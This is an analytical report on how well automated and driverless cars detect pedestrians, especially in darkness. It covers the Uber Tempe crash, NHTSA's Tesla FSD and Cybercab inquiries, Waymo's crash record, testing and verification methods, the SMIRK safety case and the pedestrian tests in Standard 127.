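At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's experimental system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise the system. In the video from the car's forward camera, the woman appears out of the dark only about two seconds before the impact.

The car also had radar and lidar, and the radar had detected her 3.6 seconds earlier, so this is not the clear case of lost signal it appears to be. The table follows the timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

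| Seconds before impact | What the software concluded |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar: a vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Lidar: an unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle driving along the next lane and an unknown object standing still |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | A bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, standing still, partly in the car's lane |
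| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path; emergency |
| 0.2 | Alert to the operator; plan to slow down gradually |

Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no known movement. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, it predicted that she would follow the lane. So although she was walking steadily across the road, the software kept predicting that she would stand still or move alongside the car. Uber had also not designed the system to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

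The radar first detected the pedestrian 107 metres away, which left the car plenty of room to stop. At 44 mph it needed about 38 metres, assuming a half-second delay and the system's own braking limit of 7 m/s². By the time the software detected the emergency, about 22 metres were left.

Braking hard at that point, at 7 m/s², would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. But Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the system to wait one second before braking while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. If the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits after that second, it would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

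Two other safeguards failed. The Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The operator spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone, while her account was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

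Darkness contributed, since the camera picked the woman up so late. But street lamps lit the road, and investigators found that visibility was considerably better than the video suggests. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 194 metres. The officer was expecting to see someone, so an ordinary driver would probably have needed to be closer.

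Uber later simulated the crash with newer software and reported that the car would have recognised her as a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time. Although Uber ran the simulation itself, the result agrees with the timeline, in which the car's sensors detected her early enough but its software failed to respond in time.

### Tesla's visibility investigation

The clearest evidence that lighting can cause problems for production cars comes from Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system. It steers and controls speed using cameras alone, and a human must supervise it at all times.

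NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. In one of them, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a 2021 Model Y hit and killed a pedestrian. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the nine incidents the agency had identified by March 2026, including that death and one injury.

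The investigation is mainly about what Tesla calls degradation detection, software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

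Glare is a different problem from a missed detection alone. Software can't restore what glare has hidden, but it can detect that part of the image is unusable and slow the car or call for help. A supervised car can hand the problem to its driver if it does so early enough, while a driverless car has to handle it without one.

Tesla started work on an update to the degradation software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. That is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented three crashes, and it suggests the other six would have happened anyway.

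Calculating a crash rate from the nine incidents would also require knowing how far people drove with FSD in glare, fog and dust. A fair comparison would need the crash rate of people driving without FSD in the same conditions. NHTSA believes such crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla said that limitations in its data kept it from identifying them consistently.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and added six more incidents to examine. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this stage usually takes up to 18 months and is normally the last before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall.

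The next step was NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 numbered requests. Some of the answers could fill the gaps in the evidence:

- The letter asks for the monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would help in estimating a crash rate.
- It asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, compared with clear conditions.
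- It asks for tests of the photon-counting method that Tesla has said removes the problem of glare, and which vehicles have it.
- It asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

NHTSA also wants the background to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone is not evidence of what Tesla's engineers found. The letter also lists public statements about FSD, including Elon Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions", which gives drivers who believe it less reason to keep watching the road in fog.

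The investigation does not cover ordinary darkness, so it won't show how well FSD detects a pedestrian in a dark coat on an unlit road. The letter defines reduced visibility as circumstances the vehicle cannot clear, and a footnote says headlights may clear darkness. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. The investigation was still open in early December 2026, and NHTSA had not announced a recall.

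### How risky is the dark for human drivers?

People also do badly at night. If a quarter of all driving happens at night (an assumed share), AAA's figure of 77 per cent for American pedestrian deaths at night implies that the number of deaths per mile is

(0.77/0.25) / (0.23/0.75) ≈ 10

times as high at night as by day. Poor visibility is only part of the reason. Drivers are more often drunk or tired at night, and so are pedestrians.

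Human drivers' risk also rises steeply after dark, so a driverless car can be less safe at night than by day and still be safer than a human driving at night. The detection losses in earlier sections don't show whether the car is safer than a human, because they compare a detector at night with the same detector by day.

### Waymo's record

The largest body of evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo. By June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel in the five areas where Waymo compares them with human drivers. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, then subtracts the number its own cars had.

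It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, a reduction of 95 per cent, and 357 fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, a reduction of 82 per cent. The number of crashes for Waymo and for the comparison group can be calculated from these figures. The last column gives a rough 95 per cent confidence interval, which treats Waymo's crashes as independent random events.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Rough interval |
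|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78–86% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. The intervals don't account for error in the human figures, but those figures would have to be several times too high to cancel the driverless cars' advantage.

The results for pedestrians are similar. In a post of 24 September 2026 covering 270 million miles, Waymo reports 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists and 82 per cent fewer involving motorcyclists. In an earlier paper covering 56.7 million miles, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo reported reductions of 92, 82 and 82 per cent. The reductions held as the distance grew almost fivefold.

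Waymo produced these comparisons itself, which is a reason for caution, but there are outside checks. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, and that the fleet's crash data go to federal safety authorities. It would be hard for Waymo to hide a serious crash. The human figures depend more on judgement, because somebody has to decide which roads and which human crashes are comparable. According to an older version of its safety page, Waymo used human crash rates for surface streets.

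The comparison counts every crash, regardless of fault. This is the right measure of how much harm the cars are involved in, but a less precise measure of their perception. For example, better pedestrian detection would not prevent a speeding driver from running into the back of a stopped Waymo car.

The record also covers a limited range of conditions. Analysts cited by Quartz note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles supply 89 per cent of the miles, so the record includes very little snow. The result depends on all the sensors on these cars, so it can't show how a camera detector would perform alone.

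### Could Waymo's cars still be worse at night?

None of the Waymo figures above separates day from night. They nevertheless limit how badly the cars can be doing in the dark. Let r be Waymo's crashes as a fraction of those expected from human drivers, and s the share of the expected human crashes that happen in some condition, such as darkness. Even if every one of Waymo's crashes happened in that condition, its crashes there as a fraction of the human ones would be at most

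r / s

For injury crashes with pedestrians, r is 0.07. If 40 per cent of the expected human crashes happen at night (another assumed share), the ratio at night is at most 0.07/0.40, or 0.175. Waymo's cars would then have at least 82 per cent fewer of these crashes at night than human drivers.

| Share of expected human crashes | Highest possible Waymo crashes, as a multiple of human crashes |
|---|---|
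| 40% | 0.18 |
| 7% | 1 |
| 1% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 70 |

The share has to reflect the hours and streets that Waymo's cars drive, so the exact bound for night is uncertain. But unless they hardly drive at night, the overall record is strong evidence that darkness in general doesn't make them more dangerous to pedestrians than human drivers are. It is much weaker evidence about conditions that account for only a small share of human crashes.

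### Dawn and dusk

Dawn and dusk may be one such condition. *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with driving automation or driver assistance with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. It found that automated driving systems were generally less likely than human drivers to crash in similar situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning.

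The 5.25 is an odds ratio calculated from crashes alone, not a crash rate per mile. It means that a larger proportion of the automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened at dawn or dusk. Suppose that human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, four of them at dawn or dusk, and automated cars have 20 crashes over the same distance. The human odds are 4 to 96. Multiplying them by 5.25 gives odds of about 0.22 to 1, so about 18 per cent of the automated cars' crashes, or 3.6 of the 20, happen at dawn or dusk. That is still slightly fewer than the human drivers' four, but the automated cars' advantage is much smaller than at other times.

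The opposite is also possible. If the automated cars had as many crashes overall as human drivers, they would have 18 at dawn or dusk, compared with four for the humans. The study can't show which is true without data on how far each group drove in each kind of light.

There are other reasons for doubt. Companies must report even minor collisions of automated cars, while many minor crashes between ordinary cars are never reported to the police, so the two sets of crashes may not be alike. Automated cars may also have done an unusual amount of their driving at dawn and dusk. Twilight is short, so the estimate probably depends on few crashes. The study appeared in 2024, before Waymo's cars had driven most of their 271 million miles.

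The finding is a good reason to publish crashes and mileage by time of day, but it is weak evidence that today's driverless cars are more dangerous at dusk than human drivers.

### A good average with a blind spot

A person lying on an unlit road is a much rarer case, and the detection studies contain almost no data on it. As an invented example, suppose a driverless car meets such a person once in 100 million miles and always hits them, while a human driver would hit them one time in five. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, the cars would have about 2.7 such crashes, compared with about 0.5 for human drivers.

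The car would be five times as dangerous as a person in this situation, and its overall record would still look excellent. Waymo had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a reduction of 95 per cent. That published average would be the same even if nearly all of the three had come from this one blind spot, though there is no evidence that they did.

The record rules out blind spots that are both common and severe. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles make it unlikely, at 95 per cent confidence, that a fault causes a serious crash more often than about once in 35 million miles. Rarer faults could go undetected for a long time, and proving their absence by driving alone would take an impractical number of miles.

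Cars with the same software and sensors are likely to fail in the same way, whereas one human driver may miss a cyclist whom the next would see. A fault that causes one serious crash per 100 million miles would cause about ten a year in a fleet that drives a billion miles a year. If the company recognised the pattern, it could correct the fault in every car at once. But a software update could also introduce a new fault in every car, and the miles driven with the old version would provide little warning of it.

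## Can testing before deployment show that perception is safe enough?

Waymo gathered its safety record by putting driverless cars on public roads. A company that has not yet done so needs other evidence. Testing a random sample of cases puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Searching for failures reveals particular weaknesses, and a mathematical proof can guarantee that a network's output stays the same when an image changes slightly. A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. All of these approaches are weakest for rare combinations of light and pose.

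### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose a detector misses a share p of pedestrians. If the trials are independent, the chance that it finds all of n pedestrians is (1 − p)ⁿ. A test with no misses rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, every value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5 per cent. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

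p ≈ 3/n

Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a miss. A single miss raises the number to about 47,000. Each trial has to be a separate encounter. Ten frames of one pedestrian count as roughly one trial if whatever causes a miss in the first frame also causes one in the rest.

The result applies only to the mixture of conditions in the sample. If ten of the 30,000 people are lying on an unlit road, a detector that misses one such person in 50 still has an 82 per cent chance of finding all ten. To rule out such a weakness, engineers would have to test each condition separately. Five kinds of light and eight poses make 40 combinations, which at 30,000 trials each would take 1.2 million trials without a miss. If each run on a test track took, say, ten minutes, the testing would take 200,000 hours.

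Even 1.2 million trials would leave some doubt. Each of the 40 tests has a 5 per cent chance of passing a detector whose failure rate is just over the limit, so a detector that was just over the limit in every combination would pass about two of the tests by luck. To be 95 per cent confident about all 40 combinations at once, testers would need about 67,000 trials without a failure in each, or 2.7 million in total.

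### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied the same reasoning to whole cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive

3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

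That is the best case. If some deaths occur, testers have to estimate their rate, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20 per cent requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. A claim about one cause of death, such as failing to detect pedestrians at night, would need more miles than a claim about all deaths, because the acceptable rate would be lower.

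Google's driverless-car project, which became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015. Waymo's comparison with human drivers now covers about 271 million miles, but the cars drove those miles after the company had decided they were safe enough to release.

One objection is that the calculation ignores everything engineers know about a car before it starts driving. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher argues that engineers should ask how much safe driving adds to the confidence they already have. Suppose they are 90 per cent sure that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and think that otherwise it is twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance that the car has the higher rate falls from 10 to 1.4 per cent. If they had started only 50 per cent sure of the lower rate, that chance would still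 be 11 per cent after the same driving. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the conclusion depends on the starting confidence, and the researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove. Most of the case for releasing a car therefore has to come from evidence other than test mileage.

### Searching for failures

Most cases in random trials are easy, so some testing methods search for hard ones. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes several of these methods. DeepTest alters driving images and checks whether the network's outputs for the original and altered versions are related as they should be. For example, a steering network should output nearly the same angle if the picture gets slightly darker. This can detect errors without labelling any new images. DeepXplore adjusts an image until several similar networks disagree, which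 means that at least one is wrong. It can't find errors that all the networks share, as when five classifiers all labelled a stretcher as a matchstick.

Other methods search through whole traffic situations in a simulator. Researchers have used an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II in this way to test systems that detect pedestrians. A search of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. Simulate a set of scenarios with different speeds, positions and weather.
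2. Score each one by how badly it went, for instance by how close the car came to the pedestrian.
3. Keep the worst scenarios, mix their settings and change some of them slightly.
4. Simulate the new scenarios and repeat.

A quick approximation of the simulator can first filter out scenarios that are unlikely to produce failures. A decision tree fitted to the results can then identify the conditions in which failures cluster, such as "pedestrian from the right, low sun, car above 40 km/h". This is more useful to an engineer than a list of crashes, because it identifies a weakness that new training data or a narrower operational design domain could address.

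As with Alcorn's search for failing poses, the share of failures found this way is not a failure rate, but it is sometimes possible to correct for the search's bias towards failures. If the search draws scenario x with a known probability q(x), and x occurs on the road with probability p(x), the failure rate can be estimated as

(1/n) Σ F(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where F(x) is 1 if the scenario fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of 1,000 simulated runs involve someone lying on a dark road and the car fails in 50 of those and in no others. The raw failure rate is 5 per cent. If such people make up one in 100,000 real encounters, the corrected rate is one in a million.

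The correction needs a reliable value for p(x), but nobody has good data on how often cars meet people lying on dark roads. An evolutionary search also doesn't draw scenarios with known probabilities, so the formula can't be applied to it directly. If the search finds no failures, that doesn't give a bound of 3/n on the failure rate, because its runs are not independent random trials and may all have explored the wrong region.

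### Proving that an output cannot change

A proof can cover infinitely many images, such as every version of a photograph whose brightness differs from the original by up to 2 per cent, whereas testing checks images individually. The simplest method replaces each pixel value with an interval, then calculates, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each of the network's internal values. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for every other class, the network will label every version of the photograph "pedestrian".

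One step of such a calculation might be y = 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and b between 0.1 and 0.2. Interval arithmetic gives a range for y of 0.6 to 0.9. But if a and b are neighbouring pixels that brighten by the same amount, so that b is always a − 0.3, y can only range from 0.7 to 0.8. The calculated range includes every possible value but is too wide, and the excess can grow over many layers until nothing can be proved. Splitting the brightness range into smaller pieces gives narrower ranges for y but takes more computation.

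Detectors need an extra step because their boxes can move. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, calculate an interval for each edge of the box and find the lowest IoU with the true box that any box within those intervals could have. Suppose the true box is 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box's side edges can each be off by up to 5 pixels and its top and bottom edges by up to 10. The lowest possible IoU is then 0.64, so the box would always count as a correct detection at the usual threshold of 0.5.

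Cohen and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits placed on black 90 × 90 images and on simulated runways in 256 × 256 images. Their small networks always output exactly one box, so they could not miss an object by outputting no box. The largest brightness change they tried on the runways was 0.02, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas nightfall changes the light on an unlit road by a factor of many thousands.

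Camera movement is harder, because each pixel's value can change irregularly as edges in the scene pass across it. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) work out how each pixel's value changes as the camera turns or moves. They enclose the resulting curve between straight lines and pass those lines to a verifier, the software that attempts the proof. They tested only classifiers, and the table gives the percentage of images for which they could prove that the correct label would not change.

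| What the classifier recognises | Camera change | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Turn of up to 1° | 76 |
| Handwritten digits | Turn of up to 5° | 25 |
| Handwritten digits | Turn of up to 10° | 0 |
| Road signs | Turn of up to 5° | 0 |
| Whether a runway is visible | Rotation of 1° | 1 |
| Whether a runway is visible | Movement of 10 cm | 16 |

The method can fail to find a proof even when the classifier works, either because the straight lines allow for some images that no camera position could produce or because the run times out, as many of the road-sign runs did. When the camera changes position, the method works only for flat objects such as signs and road markings, because moving around a pedestrian reveals parts of the person that are not in the original image.

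The annual competition for verifiers gives a broader picture of what they can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a task that uses a simplified YOLO detector. The verifier must prove that, after any small change to the image, at least one box still finds the object with enough confidence. The images are 52 × 52 pixels, less than a third of the height of the adult 22 metres from the car in the earlier examples, who is 190 pixels tall. Another task covers camera rotations of about 0.00025 degrees.

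Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list a classifier of small everyday photographs that labels 83.5 per cent of them correctly. It can be proved to label 66.0 per cent correctly even if each pixel changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. A version of the same design trained for changes of up to 8 steps labels only 57.2 per cent correctly, and can be proved correct on 35.5 per cent.

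The verifiers make mistakes too. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The winner solved 3,164 tasks and gave one such answer, while the worst verifier gave 955. Researchers are working on verifiers that output a proof for separate software to check, which would make such errors easier to catch.

*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) notes that existing methods can verify only the local robustness of deep-learning detectors, meaning their stability around one given image. A proof for a photograph of one pedestrian doesn't apply to the next pedestrian. This is the most important gap, and faster verifiers would not close it. Proving that a detector finds every pedestrian would require a mathematical definition of which images contain one, and nobody has such a definition. Local proofs can still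 rule out erratic behaviour, such as a detector losing a person because the picture became 1 per cent darker.

### A safety case for a braking system

Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system that runs in a simulator. They followed AMLAS, a University of York procedure under which developers must produce 34 pieces of evidence, from requirements to test logs. When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLO detector checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian there. If so, the car brakes.

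SMIRK's main requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something else. They rated ghost braking as much harder for the driver to control, since a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system misses but can't easily undo an emergency stop.

SMIRK's operating limits are very narrow: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The pedestrian has to be upright. SMIRK is not designed to detect people who are sitting or lying on the road.

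The data came from 4,928 simulated scenarios with eight human figures, and another 100 with simple shapes such as cones and spheres. Borg and colleagues trained the detector on three of the figures, used two for internal tests, and kept a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker for the final test. Engineers who had not worked on the detector ran that test on 208,884 images. It was good to keep the figures separate, because the detector could otherwise have passed by memorizing them.

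| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With rejection of unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row has two limits because the written requirement allows up to 1 per cent of sequences to have too many misses, while the test report allows up to 3 per cent. The full system meets only the 3 per cent limit. A published safety case lets outsiders find this kind of discrepancy.

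In the final stage, the whole SMIRK system drove through 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. Borg and colleagues selected these from 2,430 combinations of distance, speed, direction and appearance so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking as soon as it was supposed to in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. It also ignored the simple shape in all 13 scenarios that contained one.

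In one of the two collisions, the car was travelling at 16 metres per second and the pedestrian was running towards it from 20 metres away. Borg and colleagues report that the car barely slowed down, hitting the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second. A second of hard braking should have reduced its speed by several metres per second. Something other than detection probably delayed the brakes.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

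The detector alone produced too many false alarms, so Borg and colleagues added a check that runs while the car is driving. The check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a small set of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. They trained the autoencoder on the same images as the detector. If it poorly rebuilds the area around a detected pedestrian, the input is probably unlike the training data, and SMIRK does not brake.

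The autoencoder check eliminated nearly all the false alarms but raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18 to 3.2 per cent. Across all distances it added 2,762 misses, of which 2,546 (92 per cent) were in images of men, and the only man in the final test was the construction worker. His clothes may have differed too much from the casual and business wear in the autoencoder's training images. The Honda Accord that stopped responding to a dummy in a road worker's outfit may have had a different fault, but in both cases average results would have hidden a problem with one kind of pedestrian.

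SMIRK also continues to reject an object after rejecting it once, whatever later frames contain. One mistaken rejection can therefore prevent braking for the rest of the encounter, so the miss rate for single images is a poor guide to the risk. No mistaken rejection prevented braking in the 25 driving tests, four of which included the construction worker.

Rejection works this way because SMIRK's design treats ghost braking as a serious hazard and has a driver as a backup. A driverless car could instead slow down for an unfamiliar object. It would still need another way to find pedestrians the detector misses, because the autoencoder examines only objects the detector has already labelled as pedestrians.

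### What the SMIRK case leaves unproved

Borg and colleagues conclude that they have enough evidence for SMIRK's machine-learning component within its operating limits, but warn that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. Their test results support only the narrower claim that the component mostly meets its numerical requirements in one simulator. The 93 per cent threshold comes from an example in AMLAS, and other thresholds come from earlier research. None is based on an acceptable number of crashes, so meeting them doesn't show that the system is safe enough.

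The number of images also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 208,884 test images show only three human figures, in 1,848 scenarios. The sample is therefore closer to three than to 200,000 for judging whether the detector recognises people who look different from those in its training data. If the 25 driving tests had been a random sample, braking in all of them would rule out only failure rates above about 11 per cent.

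The operating limits in Borg and colleagues' safety case exclude darkness, low sun and unusual postures. This is a legitimate way to keep a safety case manageable, and they are open about it. But a driverless taxi company can't exclude people who have fallen over, and each condition it adds to its safety case needs its own requirements, data and tests.

### Monitoring after release

Operating limits help only if the car can detect when it is about to leave them. Halin, Piérard and colleagues (2024), in *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization*, trained networks to estimate rain, fog, cloud, the height of the sun and other conditions from a camera image. The networks output a range of likely values, because different weather can produce nearly identical pictures. A car approved only for daylight could stop or hand over to a backup system if the networks estimate that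 the sun is probably below the horizon.

All the models Halin and colleagues tested were overconfident, meaning the true conditions fell within the predicted ranges less often than they should have. A car relying on them could keep driving in fog it was not designed for. The images were also simulated. When Borg and colleagues' autoencoder examined the whole image, it could detect large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog but missed unfamiliar objects. A car would probably need separate checks for unfamiliar conditions and unfamiliar objects.

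Monitoring a whole fleet can reveal faults too rare to appear in testing. Suppose a fault causes one serious crash every 10 million miles. A test of 1 million miles has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. A fleet that drives 30 million miles has a 95 per cent chance, but by then it would have had three such crashes on average. Near misses give an earlier warning. If the same fault causes 100 late emergency stops for every crash, a fleet has a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one such stop within 300,000 miles.

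Engineers can also work backwards from late detections. When a car first detects a pedestrian only 10 metres away, they can replay the earlier frames, mark where she was and measure how long the detector missed her. This produces labelled examples of cases missing from the original training data. Kalra and Paddock recommend that regulations also be designed from the start to change as the technology develops.

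Monitoring works least well when no sensor detects a pedestrian. If she gets out of the way in time, the car's log may contain no sign of a near miss.

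## What do laws and standards require of perception?

Federal law does not require an American carmaker to produce a safety case like SMIRK's or to get a car approved before selling it. Makers certify their own cars, and the regulator, NHTSA, can check afterwards. Standard 127 will be the first federal standard to test whether a car detects pedestrians. It takes effect for most new cars in September 2029, though NHTSA has proposed delaying that to 2031. Several other countries require approval before use, but they rarely specify the lighting in which a car must detect a person or the postures it must recognize.

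### Self-certification and the Cybercab

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, driverless cars without a permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that they met every applicable federal safety standard. The day service began, NHTSA opened an audit of the process and technical data behind that certification. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) gives the number of cars as about 1,000.

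A week later, the agency sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the law forbids a maker to issue a certificate if, with reasonable care, it would have had reason to know that the certificate was materially false or misleading. A maker that believes its certificate can therefore still break the law by checking too little.

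The audit is mainly about equipment. One standard requires a foot control for the brakes, and the Cybercab has no brake pedal. Tesla may argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car without a human driver, and NHTSA asked which standards Tesla had treated as not applying. Tesla has replied, but the public version is a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*), so outsiders can't judge the certificate.

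A maker whose car can't meet a standard may instead ask for an exemption. NHTSA then has to publish the application, invite public comment and make specific findings, according to a Federal Register notice. Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, won an exemption in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). An exemption would limit how many cars Tesla could build, and Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that Elon Musk wants to produce millions of Cybercabs.

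NHTSA has also begun eight sets of changes to the standards, including those for brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the existing rules stay in force until NHTSA finishes.

None of this tests perception. Tesla could win every argument about pedals and mirrors without showing that a Cybercab can detect someone lying on a dark road. NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect, but by then the cars are already in use. States can add their own requirements, such as California's permits for driverless cars.

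### The pedestrian tests in Standard 127

Standard 127 requires cars and light trucks weighing up to 4,536 kilograms fully loaded to have automatic emergency braking that responds to vehicles and pedestrians. In the pedestrian tests, the car must warn its driver and then avoid touching the dummy. The table is based on the text of eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. NHTSA may choose any speed within each range.

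| Pedestrian | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right at 5 km/h, in line with the middle of the car | 10–60 km/h | Daylight; dark on low beams; dark on high beams |
| The same, in line with the right-hand side of the car | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| Child crossing from behind two parked cars at 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | Daylight |
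| Adult standing still, facing away | 10–55 km/h | Daylight; dark on low beams; dark on high beams |
| Adult walking away from the car at 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Daylight; dark on low beams; dark on high beams |

The night tests are harder than AAA's, which were run at 40 km/h, because stopping from 60 km/h takes more than twice the distance. To pass, a car also has to avoid the dummy on both low and high beams.

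"Daylight" means at least 2,000 lux and "dark" at most 0.2 lux, not counting light from the car's own lamps. The tests don't cover the 10,000-fold range in between, which includes much of dusk and the 20 lux recommended for pedestrian crossings. At 20 lux, two of the cars that Kidd and Spivey tested sometimes did worse than in dimmer light.

The standard also excludes rain, fog and smoke, as well as driving roughly towards or away from the sun when it is less than 15 degrees above the horizon. These exclusions limit both the tests and the basic requirement that the system work, so a car that never braked for anyone in the rain could still comply.

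The dummies are always upright, never crouching, lying down or using a wheelchair, and the child dummy appears only in daylight. No scenario varies the clothing, so the standard would not reveal a car that fails to respond to people wearing reflective strips. The standard does not mention camera position but covers it better, because the requirement applies to the finished vehicle. A maker therefore can't rely on good results from the same software in a model whose cameras are mounted elsewhere.

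Two further tests check for false braking. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars in the other, and the system must not add 0.25 g or more of braking in either. Both tests take place in daylight, so a manufacturer could pass the night tests by lowering the detector's confidence threshold in the dark, and neither false-braking test would detect the resulting false alarms.

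### Does it apply to driverless cars?

The standard applies to vehicles according to their type and weight and makes no exception for driverless cars, but some of its requirements are written for cars with a driver. The warning has to appear near the driver's line of sight and reach a set loudness beside the driver's right ear, and some tests with other vehicles involve pressing a brake pedal.

The pedestrian tests need no brake pedal, so NHTSA could run something very close to them on a Cybercab. But the text leaves unclear whether or how the other requirements apply to a car without a driver's seat or pedals, and a maker could argue that they don't. The standard also tests only emergency braking, so a driverless car could pass and still choose a dangerous path or fail to slow early for someone at the kerb.

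### From the 2024 rule to the proposed delay

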